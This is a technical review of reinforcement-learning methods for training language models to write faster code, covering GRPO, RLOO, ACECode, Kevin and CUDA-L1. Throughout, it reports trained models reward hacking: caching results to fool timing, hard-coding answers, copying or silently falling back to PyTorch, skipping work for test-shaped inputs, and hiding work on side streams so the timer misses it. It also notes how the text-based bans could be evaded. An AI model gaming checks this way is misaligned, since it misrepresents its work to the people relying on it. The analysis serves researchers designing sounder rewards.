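Suppose a group has eight correct programs, and four of them execute 2% fewer instructions than the others, earning a reward of 1.02 instead of 1. GRPO gives the faster programs an advantage of +1 and the slower ones −1, the same advantages it would give four correct programs with a reward of 1 and four wrong ones with a reward of 0. RLOO gives about ±0.011 in the first case and ±0.57 in the second, so under RLOO a 2% saving counts for about a fiftieth as much as getting the answer right.

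In practice, "error-insensitive" means that small errors in the speed signal have small effects. Feng and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned model with both GRPO and RLOO. GRPO improved program speed more quickly, but correctness fell after five to ten episodes of training, while under RLOO it did not fall. Rounding the rewards before GRPO used them removed most of the difference. This supports the explanation that GRPO magnifies small differences in reward, since rounding makes nearly equal rewards equal.

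Neither remedy helps against large errors, and the model found ways to produce them. The harness ran each program several times on the same inputs and averaged the run times. The model learned to add an LRU cache, a Python feature that stores a function's answers. After the first run, the program only had to look up the stored answer, so the average made it seem much faster than it was. For a task on Fibonacci numbers, the model wrote a table of the values up to the 30th. The program passed because the tests did not go beyond the table.

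Both are reward hacking. Fixing the first requires a fresh process for each run, and fixing the second requires a wider range of test inputs. Feng and colleagues do not report how often such programs appeared, so it is hard to tell how much the programs distorted the training.

### High-contrast inputs

A slow algorithm and a fast one can take nearly the same time on a small input. To get "high-contrast" speed signals, the team generated inputs on which fast and slow algorithms have very different running times, and used these inputs to compute the speed part of the reward.

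When training started from the base model, which has had no instruction training, these inputs raised the speed score from 81.9 to 90.8 on EvalPerf, a benchmark of 109 simpler Python tasks, and from 76.9 to 80.6 on Mercury. The share of correct programs fell by 2.8 percentage points on EvalPerf and 2.0 on Mercury. Feng and colleagues attribute this loss partly to limited test coverage, which allows a fast but faulty program to pass during training.

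When training started from the instruction-tuned model, speed was again higher with high-contrast inputs, by about two points on each benchmark. However, the results without high-contrast inputs are identical for the two starting models to two decimal places in all four columns. Two separate training runs would hardly ever agree that closely. Either one run served as the control for both models or someone copied a row by mistake, so one of the two comparisons probably lacks a proper control.

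### What each phase contributed

The table gives the main results. "Speed" is each benchmark's own score, which ranks a program against a collection of existing solutions, and "correct" is the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt.

| Training | EvalPerf speed | EvalPerf correct | Mercury speed | Mercury correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 77.5 | 74.8 | 77.2 |
| DPO only | 88.5 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 84.4 |
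| RLOO only | 82.0 | 82.5 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| DPO, then RLOO | 88.8 | 84.3 | 79.0 | 90.8 |

On average, DPO alone raised the speed score by 6.4 points, compared with 7.75 for the full method. RLOO alone raised correctness by 8.8 points, compared with 10.2 for the full method. The combination beats either method in every column, which supports using both. But the results don't show that correctness has to come first, because nobody ran the phases in the opposite order. Feng and colleagues also don't state which mix of pairs produced the DPO-only result, so that model may differ from the one that entered the second phase.

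The trained 7B model solves slightly fewer tasks than the untrained 32B version of the same model (87.6% against 89.9%) but has a higher speed score (83.9 against 79.0).

A test of four starting points gives more direct evidence on the order of training. The results are averages over the two benchmarks after online training with high-contrast inputs.

| Starting model | Speed | Correct |
|---|---|---|
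| Base model | 85.7 | 83.4 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 81.6 | 84.4 |
| After DPO with 10% speed pairs | 83.9 | 86.6 |
| After DPO with 50% speed pairs | 83.5 | 85.0 |

Starting from the more accurate DPO model produced the highest share of correct programs, as the two-phase plan predicts. But starting from the base model, with no correctness phase, produced the fastest code. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the base model's programs, which gives online training a wider range to draw on. If speed matters more than the three percentage points of correctness lost, these results favour skipping the first phase.

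The figures for the instruction-tuned model match an earlier GRPO run exactly, so this test seems to have used GRPO throughout. It can therefore be compared with the final system, which used RLOO from the same kind of DPO model and reached 83.9 for speed and 87.6% correct. After a good first phase, switching to RLOO raised correctness by about one percentage point and did not improve speed. The choice of algorithm, which Feng and colleagues call crucial, seems to matter much less when the model starts out accurate.

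### When speed and correctness conflict

An earlier system put both goals into one reward from the start. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *ACECode*, gave a program −0.5 for a compile error and −0.3 for a failed test. A correct program earned

R = 0.5 + 0.5 × min((T_ref / T)^k, 1)

where T is its running time, T_ref is that of a fast human solution and k controls how sharply the reward falls for slow programs. They trained four open models of about 7 billion parameters with PPO, the older algorithm that needs a second network.

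All four models improved, by 0.8 to 7.1 percentage points in correctness and by 0.5% to 10.9% in average running time. The published percentages fit a test set of about 126 problems, so the smallest gain in correctness amounts to one extra problem. Yang and colleagues trained one model for longer, and its speed fell below its original level after 18 passes through the data and its correctness after 24. They suspect overfitting.

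In both systems, a correct program always outscores a failed one. But training favours the approach with the higher average reward, so the model can still learn to choose a fast approach that sometimes fails over a safe, slow one.

Suppose the fast approach doubles the speed. Under ACECode, with k = 1 and a fast program that ties the human solution, the safe program earns 0.75, the fast one earns 1 and a failure earns −0.3. The fast approach has the higher expected reward only if it is correct at least 81% of the time. Under the Alibaba reward, if the safe program is the slowest correct one in its group, it earns 1, the fast one earns 1.69 and a failure earns 0, so the threshold is 59%. For a speedup of about 2.7 or more, the threshold is 50%.

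So the second phase of the Alibaba method discourages risky optimizations less than ACECode's single reward does. This could also help explain why high-contrast inputs reduced correctness. On small inputs, a clever algorithm saves few instructions and earns almost no bonus, so there is little to gain from risking a mistake. Larger inputs increase the bonus while the penalty for failure stays the same. Feng and colleagues rely on the accurate starting model and RLOO to limit errors, and correctness held up in their final run.

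### Whether the test inputs can reveal speed

Both systems depend on benchmarks whose inputs may be too easy. ACECode used EffiBench problems for both training and testing. The Alibaba team trained partly on EffiBench and tested on EvalPerf and Mercury. Le and colleagues found that only 13.6% of the supposedly faster reference solutions in EvalPerf were measurably faster, and the share was 5.6% in EffiBench and 4.3% in Mercury.

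Some of this is due to the solutions themselves. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and fairly weak model, wrote EffiBench's "fast" versions. Le and colleagues also counted any fast version that failed tests or timed out as no faster. But people optimised the solutions in Enamel and EvalPerf by hand, and most of those showed no measurable gain either.

Small test inputs explain much of the rest. One Enamel task asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The ordinary solution checks every triple, so its running time grows with the cube of the list's length, while the fast solution's grows with the square. The longest list in the tests has six numbers, so there are only 20 triples to check. In an EffiBench task on finding the longest stretch of text without a repeated character, the longest input has ten characters.

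Counting instructions would remove most of the noise, but it could still reward the wrong program. On a list of six numbers, the better algorithm may need more instructions because it has to build a lookup table first. This is a good reason to use the Alibaba team's high-contrast inputs, even if they reduce correctness.

Le and colleagues tried a similar remedy. They had language models write ten demanding tests per task, diagnose the tests that failed and repair them. One test for the text problem used a string of a million characters. Across 1,345 tasks where the original tests had shown no difference, the new tests revealed a significant speedup in 24% or 25%, depending on which model wrote them. Tests from COFFE, an earlier generator, did so in at most 2%.

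Even among the 209 tasks with changes that could plausibly help, the new tests showed a difference in fewer than half. Some of those changes may not help much in practice, and some of the generated tests were faulty, including one that called a helper function missing from the faster solution.

Better tests can also widen the measured gap between models. With the original inputs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote significantly faster code than the ordinary solution on 9.8% of tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 5.2%, a gap of 4.6 percentage points. With tests written by DeepSeek-V3.1, the figures were 44.2% and 17.8%, a gap of 26.4 points.

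This makes Alibaba's 11-point speed gain on EvalPerf, the benchmark with the most demanding inputs, more convincing than its 4-point gain on Mercury, whose inputs seldom separate a good solution from an ordinary one. Mercury's score can still detect a program that is much slower than usual, so the drop of more than 8 points after imitation training is harder to dismiss. ACECode's results call for the same caution because its test programs took about a millisecond on average. Yang and colleagues ran each one repeatedly, but repeated runs on a small input still can't reveal a better algorithm.

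### Rewarding measured performance on a supercomputer

A study at Nagoya University avoided weak inputs by using a single task on which programs differ greatly in speed. In *Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mikasa, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 Coder 14B to write C programs that multiply two 256 × 256 matrices of double-precision numbers. The reward was the program's measured speed in GFLOPS (billions of arithmetic operations per second). Training ran on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs in Kyushu University's Genkai supercomputer, which sent each program to a 40-core node of Nagoya's Flow supercomputer for testing.

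A failed program received −100 for a bad format or a call to a forbidden library, −40 for a compile error, −30 for a timeout, −20 for a crash and −10 for a wrong result. In the first experiment, a correct program received a reward equal to its raw GFLOPS. The penalties therefore become small relative to the reward as the programs get faster. If a safe program reaches 54 GFLOPS and a risky one 225, the risky approach has the higher expected reward even if it gives a wrong result 70% of the time.

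This experiment used eight fixed prompts and tried twelve combinations of settings, each for about 200 training steps. One run jumped from 54 to 225 GFLOPS near the end. Another reached 128 GFLOPS by step 8, then fell back to about 50 and never recovered. The fastest program, at 231 GFLOPS, was a plain loop that the compiler could optimise well. It used none of the processor's vector instructions directly.

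#### Staged Quality-Diversity

The second experiment changed which optimisations the model could use. Its algorithm, Staged Quality-Diversity (SQD), has six stages:

1. Register blocking, which keeps small blocks of the result in the processor's fastest storage.
2. Cache blocking as well, which divides the matrices into pieces that fit in fast memory.
3. Vector instructions as well, which operate on eight numbers at once.
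4. Multithreading as well, which splits the work among processor cores.
5. Prefetching as well, which requests data before the program needs it.
6. All techniques.

SQD keeps a pool of programs for each stage. In every round, the fastest 40% in a stage become starting points for the next stage, where the model may add another technique. The middle 30% stay at the same stage, and the model writes new variants of them. The remaining 30%, which contain errors, go back to the model for repair. The harness runs all the new programs, GRPO updates the model with the results, and the new programs form the next pool.

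The stages are less distinct than they appear in the list, because a text search enforces the rules and checks only for vector instructions, multithreading and prefetching. In practice, the first two stages have the same restrictions and the last two have none, which leaves four levels of restriction.

For this experiment, Mikasa and colleagues divided each program's GFLOPS by the highest value in its group and multiplied by 100. The rescaling has no effect when every program in a group is correct, because GRPO cancels the scale of the rewards. But when some programs fail at an early stage where the best one reaches only 5 GFLOPS, a penalty of −100 would far outweigh any difference in speed between the correct ones. Rescaling gives the best program 100 points at every stage, which keeps differences in speed large enough to affect training.

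#### Learning compared with search

SQD would find better programs even if the model never learned, because it builds on the best ones found so far. Mikasa and colleagues therefore ran it with and without updating the model, at three levels of compiler optimisation. The figures are the best GFLOPS reached within nine rounds.

| Compiler optimisation | Search only | Search and learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
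| None (O0) | 57 | 127 | 125% |
| Basic (O1) | 474 | 549 | 16% |
| Aggressive (O3) | 392 | 463 | 18% |

Most of the performance in the best result came from search. With the aggressive compiler setting, SQD without any learning reached 392 GFLOPS, well above the 231 reached by training with fixed prompts. Learning helped most without compiler optimisation, where a program's speed depends almost entirely on how the model wrote it.

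The smaller gains are uncertain. At these speeds, one multiplication takes about 60 to 70 microseconds, so the 16% gain saves roughly 10 microseconds, averaged over three runs. Picking the best of many programs also favours lucky timings. Learning helped at all three settings, which is encouraging, but Mikasa and colleagues leave statistical tests and a full study of SQD's components to future work. The doubling with no compiler optimisation is much too large to be timer noise.

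The correctness check compared 105 of the 65,536 entries in each result with those from OpenBLAS, a standard library, so it would miss some small omissions. A program that skipped one typical row of the result would pass about two times in three, though it would gain only 0.4% in speed. More importantly, Mikasa and colleagues do not report how fast OpenBLAS runs on this task. The best program reached 20.4% of the machine's theoretical peak, but without a speed for OpenBLAS, users can't tell whether to prefer the program to the library.

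#### How far one task can generalise

The best program shows that the model learned optimizations specific to this task and matrix size. Before training, the model wrote programs that added each result to the existing values in the output matrix, as standard library routines can do. The task didn't need this, and the trained model dropped it, which saved memory traffic. It also dropped cache blocking, which only added overhead because all three matrices together take up 1.5 MB and fit easily in the processor's 27.5 MB cache.

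That second lesson would be wrong for large matrices. Three 4,096 × 4,096 matrices take up about 400 MB, and a program that doesn't divide them into blocks would keep fetching the same data from slow memory. Many of the generated programs also leave out boundary checks and assume the matrix size is a multiple of the block size or of eight. On a 250 × 250 matrix, such a program could give wrong results or write outside its memory. Mikasa and colleagues acknowledge this overfitting and propose training on varied sizes.

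The study therefore shows that a model can learn from measured performance to write faster code for one operation, at one size, on one type of processor. Mikasa and colleagues tested the model only on the multiplication it had trained on, so it is unclear whether the model learned anything about optimisation in general. Testing that would require other tasks, such as a Fourier transform or a matrix of a different shape.

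## Kevin: rewards for partial progress and repeated attempts

Kevin is a model that writes CUDA kernels to replace PyTorch programs. Researchers at Stanford University and Cognition AI trained it on 180 tasks instead of one, and it learned to revise its own kernels. They started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and published the full method in July 2025 (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, *Kevin*). On 100 unseen tasks, training raised the share with at least one correct kernel from 56% to 82% and the average speedup of the best kernel from 0.53 to 1.10.

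The reward is much simpler than RLPF's ladder. A correct kernel scores

S = 0.3 + T_base / T

where T_base is the running time of the eager PyTorch program and T is the kernel's own. Every other kernel scores 0, whether it almost works or contains no usable code. The score has no upper limit. An earlier post about the system, *Kevin-32B* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), describes a normalisation kernel with a speedup of 9.61, which would score 9.91.

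The team chose the 0.3 bonus after trying other values. With a bonus of 1, the reward levelled off and later fell, and the model focused on making kernels correct rather than faster. With no bonus, the reward also levelled off. The size of the bonus could matter because of how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose two kernels in a group of four fail, one is correct at half PyTorch's speed, and one is correct at 1.5 times its speed. The four kernels' advantages depend on the bonus as follows.

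| Kernel | No bonus | Bonus of 0.3 | Bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two failures | −0.82 | −0.88 | −0.94 |
| Correct, speedup 0.5 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.47 |
| Correct, speedup 1.5 | +1.63 | +1.55 | +1.41 |

Without the bonus, training in this group doesn't encourage the slow but correct kernel. A bonus of 1 makes training encourage it a third as strongly as the fast kernel. The evidence for 0.3 in particular is weak, though, because these trials gave the model one attempt per kernel, and the main single-attempt run also levelled off even with the 0.3 bonus.

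### Credit for a failed attempt

Baronio and colleagues blame this plateau partly on the many kernels that were one syntax fix away from working but scored 0, so that training discouraged them. The team therefore let the model correct its own kernels. For each task, the model writes 16 separate sequences (trajectories) of four attempts (turns). After a turn, the harness returns either an error message or the measured speedup, and the model writes a complete new kernel.

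QwQ-32B reasons at length before it answers, and this reasoning can reach 50,000 to 100,000 tokens after a few turns. Each new prompt therefore omits the reasoning and includes only the earlier kernels, their results and the model's brief summaries of its changes.

The reward for a turn is its own score plus all later scores in the trajectory, discounted by a factor of 0.4 per turn:

R_t = S_t + 0.4 × S_(t+1) + 0.16 × S_(t+2) + …

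Here is an example with a failed first attempt.

| Turn | Result | Own score | Reward for the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not compile | 0 | 0.64 |
| 2 | Correct, speedup 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.60 |
| 3 | Correct, speedup 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 4 | Wrong output | 0 | 0 |

The first kernel fails, but it receives a reward of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 2.0 = 0.64 because working kernels followed it. The fourth also fails and receives nothing. The first kernel's reward is a kind of partial credit, which the model gets only if it writes a correct kernel later in the trajectory.

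The developers considered two simpler rules. Rewarding each turn with its own score would give the first attempt nothing. Rewarding every turn with the best score in the trajectory would give all four turns 2.0, including the failed last one, so the rewards would not distinguish the turns that helped from those that didn't.

Baronio and colleagues also tried replacing the sum with the largest discounted score from the current turn onwards. They expected this to produce better speedups, since a user needs only the fastest kernel. To their surprise, the sum with a discount of 0.4 improved most over eight turns, although the maximum with a discount of 0.8 did better when the model had fewer turns.

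The sum favours early turns. If a model wrote a kernel worth 1.3 four times in a row, the first would earn 2.11 and the last 1.3. According to the paper, GRPO compares all 64 kernels for a task with one another, so it would favour the first of these kernels over the identical last one. This could have contributed to a problem that appeared when training went on for too long. The model began to produce repetitive nonsense, first in the final turn and then in earlier ones. The paper does not link the two, and other causes are possible.

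A warning sign appeared about 15 steps before the nonsense. QwQ-32B normally starts its reasoning with "Okay," but the trained model began to use variants such as "Okay Amigos". Penalising drift from the original model slowed learning without preventing the problem. Limiting the size of each update and changing how the training loss accounts for answer length delayed the nonsense until step 100. The final run stopped well before that, at step 40.

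### What the extra turns added

The training tasks were 90 single operations and 90 short sequences from KernelBench. The test set combined the 20 remaining KernelBench tasks of these two kinds with 80 new ones. For each new task, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a PyTorch program that joined one expensive operation, such as a convolution, to between two and five others. The team discarded programs that ran in less than 0.1 ms and sequences that KernelBench already contained. The test therefore mostly measures whether the model can handle new combinations of familiar operations. Dr. Kernel, a paper by Liu and colleagues, criticises Kevin's dataset as small and puts it at 280 samples, which matches the training and test tasks combined.

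In the main test, each model wrote 16 trajectories of eight turns for each task, or 128 kernels per task. "Any correct" is the share of tasks with at least one correct kernel. The speedup is the average over all 100 tasks of the fastest correct kernel's speedup, with unsolved tasks counted as 0.

| Model | Any correct | Mean best speedup | Best kernel beats PyTorch | Correct in one trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
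| QwQ-32B | 56% | 0.53 | 23% | 11% |
| Single-turn training | 82% | 0.85 | 43% | 45% |
| Kevin (multi-turn training) | 82% | 1.10 | 43% | 46% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 38% | 0.78 | 21% | 22% |

Single-turn training used the same score but gave the model only one attempt at each kernel. It increased correctness as much as multi-turn training did. This weakens the explanation that correctness was limited by the lack of credit for almost-working kernels, because Kevin should then have solved more tasks than the single-turn model. The two models also beat PyTorch on the same number of tasks, but Kevin achieved large speedups more often, exceeding 1.5x on 20 tasks compared with 16 for the single-turn model.

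A few tasks could account for much of the difference in average speedup. In a set of 100 tasks, one kernel with a speedup of 9.61 adds almost 0.1 to the average. For 57 of the 100 tasks, none of Kevin's 128 kernels beat PyTorch, so its average of 1.10 doesn't mean that a typical kernel was 10% faster.

Kevin's lead over o4-mini comes from solving more tasks. Dividing the mean speedup by the share of tasks solved gives about 1.34 for Kevin and 2.05 for o4-mini, so o4-mini's best kernels sped up the tasks it solved more on average, though those tasks may have been easier. Kevin, unlike o4-mini, had also trained under this harness's strict format rules.

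Kevin and the single-turn model both did better when they could revise their work during testing, but Kevin gained about three times as much. When each model wrote 128 independent kernels, the mean best speedup was 0.65 for Kevin and 0.70 for the single-turn model. With eight turns, these rose to 1.10 and 0.85.

This comparison slightly favours Kevin because it trained on 64 kernels per task at each of 40 steps, while the single-turn model trained on 16 per task at each of 50 steps. More training might not have helped the single-turn model much, since its reward had stopped rising. Quadrupling the number of trajectories in multi-turn training didn't significantly improve performance either.

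Progress can be uneven across attempts. On a test task that combines a three-dimensional convolution with three operations that take little compute, Kevin's first kernel had a speedup of 1.06, its second did not compile, and its third was correct but fell to 0.61. The fourth corrected the order of the loops and reached 1.19. After two turns of minor changes, the seventh reached 1.93 by setting the size of the convolution at compile time, which let the compiler unroll the inner loops. The eighth tried a more complex parallel scheme and returned wrong values. The published code for the seventh kernel also turns on a compiler option that trades numerical accuracy for speed, so unrolling may not explain the whole gain.

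The earlier post reported better results, with 89% of tasks solved and a mean best speedup of 1.41. But 180 of the 200 tasks in that evaluation were training tasks, so the paper's lower figures are a better guide to performance on new tasks.

### Rewards for compiling and running

Baronio and colleagues report that, before adopting the all-or-nothing score, they tried rewarding smaller models for code that parsed, compiled or ran. The models over-optimised these steps and produced kernels that compiled but gave wrong results. The researchers publish neither the reward values nor any results from these runs, so it is hard to tell how large the effect was.

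Rewarding kernels just for compiling could lead a model to settle for trivial ones. Suppose a kernel earns 0.1 for compiling, and a correct one with a speedup of 0.7 earns 1.0. A trivial kernel that always compiles but is always wrong earns 0.1 every time. If a serious attempt either works or fails to compile, it has to work more than 10% of the time to earn more on average. QwQ-32B found a correct kernel in 11% of its eight-turn trajectories, so its success rate for a single attempt was probably lower. A smaller model would succeed less often, so its serious attempts would compare even less favorably with the trivial kernel.

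RLPF gave the opposite result, although only in single runs. When Jing and colleagues removed the reward steps for failed programs, the share of correct programs fell by 15 percentage points. If both observations are right, several differences between the two studies could explain the conflict.

One difference is that RLPF started from Qwen3-32B, while Kevin's partial-credit trials used smaller models. But size alone may matter less than how often the model succeeds, and Qwen3-32B also failed most of its tasks before training.

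The tasks also differ in how much harder it is to write a correct program than one that only compiles. RLPF's model can return the baseline from its prompt unchanged and earn more than any failed program. Its safest output is therefore already a correct program, which training can then improve. Kevin's model must write new CUDA code, and copying the PyTorch program earns nothing under the final rules. A trivial kernel that compiles may be much easier to write than any correct one, so the model can get stuck writing trivial kernels.

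The gaps between rewards may matter too. In RLPF, a program with the wrong output earns less than a tenth of the top reward. Kevin's trials may have given partial progress a larger share of the top reward, but this can't be checked without the reward values.

No known experiment separates these explanations. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same kernel tasks, each with a different size of compilation reward, including zero, and then repeat the comparison with a stronger model.

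Other systems have kept some partial credit. In *AMDKernelVault*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write kernels for AMD's GPUs, with feedback on compilation, correctness and running time. They first trained it to imitate working kernels. The final model solved 34.0% of one set of PyTorch tasks on the first attempt. This result fits the idea that partial credit is safer once a model can produce correct code, but it is not a test of that idea.

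*MusaCoder* (2026), which describes a system for GPUs made by the Chinese company Moore Threads, starts giving credit later, at partial correctness. A kernel that compiles and runs but gets everything wrong earns −1, the same as one that doesn't compile. A partly correct kernel earns between −0.5 and 0, and only a fully correct one earns a positive reward. The trivial kernel from the earlier calculation would gain nothing under this scheme. A negative reward doesn't stop GRPO from encouraging a partly correct kernel, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. If the rest of the group failed completely, the update would still strongly encourage a kernel that earned −0.1.

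Kevin's developers had similar trouble when they penalized long answers. Within ten training steps, a model with 14 billion parameters stopped writing out its reasoning and its reward collapsed.

### Copying the PyTorch program

In early runs with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, reward hacking was frequent and training failed. The model found three ways to pass off the PyTorch program as its own kernel:

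- It copied the PyTorch code into its answer.
- It wrote a faulty CUDA kernel inside a try-except block, a Python construct that runs substitute code after an error. The substitute was the PyTorch version.
- It defined its program as a subclass of the original PyTorch program and added nothing, so that Python ran the inherited code.

Each method gives a correct program with a speedup of about 1, which scores 1.3. A genuine kernel that runs at 0.6 times PyTorch's speed scores 0.9. Copying therefore scores higher than any genuine kernel slower than PyTorch.

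Baronio and colleagues observed that hacking typically appears when tasks are too hard for the model, and GRPO makes the problem worse. Suppose 15 of 16 kernels fail and the other is a copy. The copy gets an advantage of +3.87, and each failure gets −0.26. Reducing the reward for the copy would not help, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. The model therefore learns to copy before it has written a correct kernel for training to reinforce.

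A better model writes more honest kernels to compete with copies, but these must be faster than PyTorch, as well as correct, to score higher than a copy. If eight kernels fail, seven are honest and run at 1.2 times PyTorch's speed, and one is a copy, the honest kernels get +1.03 and the copy gets +0.76. If the seven honest kernels instead run at 0.6 times PyTorch's speed, they get +0.88 and the copy gets +1.70.

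This helps explain why switching to QwQ-32B did not end the problem. Before training, its best correct kernel in a typical successful trajectory ran at about 0.7 times PyTorch's speed, judging from the averages in the paper. On tasks that combined several operations, the stronger model also fused the fast ones and left the slow convolution to PyTorch. Kevin's developers count this as reward hacking, but here it is classed as lazy optimisation. Later systems, including Dr. Kernel, tried other remedies.

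A lack of skill doesn't explain every hack. Zhang and colleagues point out that GPT-5.5's fake ReLU, which returned the test inputs unchanged, also contained a real CUDA kernel for inputs of any other shape. The model could write the real kernel, but its code skipped it when the input had the test's shape.

The original KernelBench harness could pass a kernel that did only part of the work. It ran the PyTorch program just before the generated kernel, and the kernel could receive the same GPU memory for its output. That memory still held the correct answer, including any values the kernel failed to compute. Kevin's team fixed this by running the generated kernel first.

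### Banning words in the code

To stop the copying, the team gave a score of 0 to kernels that contained certain words. According to the paper, a ban on "torch.nn" and "torch.nn.functional" caught direct copies. A ban on "try" and "except" caught the fallback, and a ban on "pass", Python's keyword for an empty block, caught the empty subclass. The team also rejected every answer that used PyTorch's functional operators, which stopped the model from leaving the convolution to PyTorch.

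These checks take little enough compute to run on every kernel during training, but they inspect a program's text, not its behavior. Python accepts an empty subclass that contains a line of descriptive text instead of "pass". A program can also call Nvidia's ready-made cuBLAS routines from its C++ code without mentioning "torch.nn". According to Scaling Intelligence Lab, calling PyTorch or cuBLAS instead of writing real CUDA code is a common hack on KernelBench.

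The bans can also reject legitimate kernels. The 1.93-times-faster convolution kernel uses "torch.nn" to store its weights and define its program, so a literal ban would have given it a reward of 0. Kevin's prompt allows some of these uses, so the check must have been narrower than the paper's description. A ban on "pass" could reject a kernel for a comment about a "second pass" over the data. If the search also matched parts of words, "try" would match "entry" and "geometry". The paper does not report how many legitimate kernels the bans rejected.

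Banning PyTorch operations also excludes some programs that users might prefer. PyTorch's convolutions are already highly optimised, so the fastest practical solution may keep the convolution and fuse the operations around it. KernelBench normally allows this, but Kevin had to write its own convolutions. This makes its speedups hard to compare with results under the usual rules, and may be one reason it beat PyTorch on fewer than half the tasks.

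Simon Guo, one of Kevin's developers, published a similar checker on GitHub in December 2025 (simonguozirui, 2025). It searches for the same three ways of bypassing the task, but it separates definite violations from warnings about code that might be a hack. A designer could set the score to 0 only for the violations and inspect the rest. Guo warns that the list is incomplete and does not replace checks on the running program. He also suggests a later version could analyse the structure of the code, which would at least let it distinguish a Python command from a word in a comment.

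## CUDA-L1: raw speedup as the reward, and a flaw in the timer

CUDA-L1, which the DeepReinforce team released in the same month as Kevin, omits the small correctness bonus that Kevin adds to the speedup. The reward for a correct program is its speedup over PyTorch, and the reward for a failed one is 0. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) first reported a mean speedup of 17.7x on KernelBench's 250 tasks. The benchmark's timer had missed much of the work, and the mean speedup is 3.12x with a corrected timer.

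### Three phases

The starting model was DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. With five attempts at each of the 250 tasks, it beat PyTorch by more than 1% on only 9.

In the first phase, six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, wrote programs for every task. Each had up to 20 tries per task and stopped after two working programs. This gave 2,105 working programs out of a possible 3,000, and the team trained DeepSeek-V3 to imitate them.

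In the second phase, the model wrote a batch of programs, the harness discarded those that failed, and the team trained the model on the rest, then repeated the cycle. Speed didn't matter unless a program took over 1,000 times as long as the baseline, which counted as a failure. This is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a working program and 0 for any other, without subtracting an average reward. Training was less stable when Li and colleagues subtracted the average. They suspect that, with so many programs still failing, the subtraction produced too many updates that made the model's own output less likely.

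The third phase was the first to train for speed, and it used GRPO with an unusual prompt. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is used to update the model's weights but doesn't appear in the prompt. Li and colleagues put two earlier programs for the same task into the prompt, each with its measured speedup. The model must explain why one is faster, describe a better approach and then write the program. They call this contrastive reinforcement learning. Kevin's prompts also contained measured speeds, but only those of earlier attempts in the same trajectory. CUDA-L1 draws its examples from a database of working programs found during training, so a good idea from one rollout can reach all later ones.

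The two examples should be fast, and they should differ enough in speed to be worth comparing. The team therefore sorted the programs into buckets by speedup and drew one program from each of two different buckets, with a preference for the faster buckets:

P(i) = exp((s_i − μ) / τ) / Σ_j exp((s_j − μ) / τ)

Here s_i is the average speedup in bucket i, μ is the mean over all buckets, and τ controls how strong the preference is. Subtracting μ has no effect on the choice, because the factor exp(−μ/τ) cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Li and colleagues say that the subtraction prevents large scores from dominating.

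Large scores can therefore dominate. Suppose the buckets for a task average 1, 2 and 18. The top bucket has a probability above 99.99% with τ = 1, and still has 93% with τ = 5. This is useful if the 18 is a real speedup, but if it is false, nearly every prompt for the task shows the program behind it as an example of fast code, and GRPO rewards the rollouts that copy it.

### Half an hour per program

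Because GRPO can turn a small timing error into a large advantage, the team measured speed with unusual care.

| Step | Error it removes |
|---|---|
| Use a GPU with no other work on it | Slowdowns caused by other programs |
| Run the baseline and the new program in every round, in random order | Drift in the GPU's speed, and the advantage of running second on a warmed-up GPU |
| Repeat the rounds for 30 minutes | Random variation from run to run |
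| Average the results within seven buckets, and discard the measurement if the averages vary too much | Sessions too unstable to trust |
| Take the median of the seven averages | Distortion by a few extreme readings |
| Cut the speedup to two decimals, towards 1 | Tiny gains and losses that may be noise |
| Repeat on a second GPU if the speedup is above 3 or over twice the previous best, and accept it only if the two results differ by less than 10% | Faults of one card or one session |

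(These seven buckets hold timings of a single program and have nothing to do with the buckets of example programs.)

Half an hour is enough time for between tens of thousands and a million rounds. If a single round is typically off by 10%, the average of 10,000 independent rounds is off by about 0.1%. Rounds are not fully independent, because a disturbance can last for minutes, but the median helps with this. If each bucket covers about four consecutive minutes, a short disturbance distorts one or two averages and leaves the median almost unchanged.

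Two of the rules have odd effects. The team discards a measurement if the variance between buckets exceeds 0.005, a standard deviation of about 0.07. That is 7% of the speedup for a program that only matches the baseline, but about 0.1% for a program 64 times as fast, so the rule as written is strictest with the fastest programs. The rounding rule sensibly gives exactly 1 to any program within 1% of the baseline's speed. Further from 1, it can widen the gap between two similar speedups, as when 1.119 and 1.121 become 1.11 and 1.12.

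The protocol is also expensive. With eight rollouts per task, a single pass through the 250 tasks would need 1,000 GPU-hours for timing alone.

Most of these steps reduce random error, and the random order cancels one known bias, but they don't remove unknown biases. If the timer misses 90% of a program's work in every round, the program looks ten times as fast in all seven bucket averages, in their median, and on the second GPU. For example, the false mean speedup in the early CUDA-L1 figures was 17.7 on an Nvidia A100, the GPU used for training, and between 13.9 and 19.0 on five other kinds of GPU.

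### What the timer missed

A GPU takes its work from queues, which CUDA calls streams. KernelBench's harness placed a start marker in the main queue, ran the program, and placed an end marker in the same queue. The GPU recorded the time when it reached each marker, and the harness used the difference as the running time.

This timing is accurate for a program that keeps all its work in the main queue. But a program can create other queues, which the GPU processes alongside the main one. When a generated program moved its work to another queue, the GPU could reach the end marker almost immediately, while the computation was still running. The harness then waited for the whole GPU to finish, but it had already recorded the end time. The output could therefore be complete and correct when the harness checked it, so the program could pass the correctness gate.

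DeepReinforce's own post, *CUDA-L1* (2025), reports that 82 of 250 programs (32.8%) exploited the flaw, producing a false overall speedup of 18x. Extra queues also have a legitimate use, because they let independent operations overlap, so banning them would have slowed some programs. Instructions in the prompt were not enough. DeepReinforce changed the harness so that the main queue waits for the program's other queues before it reaches the end marker. This covers only the queues that the harness tracks, while waiting for the entire GPU to finish before recording the end time would cover every queue.

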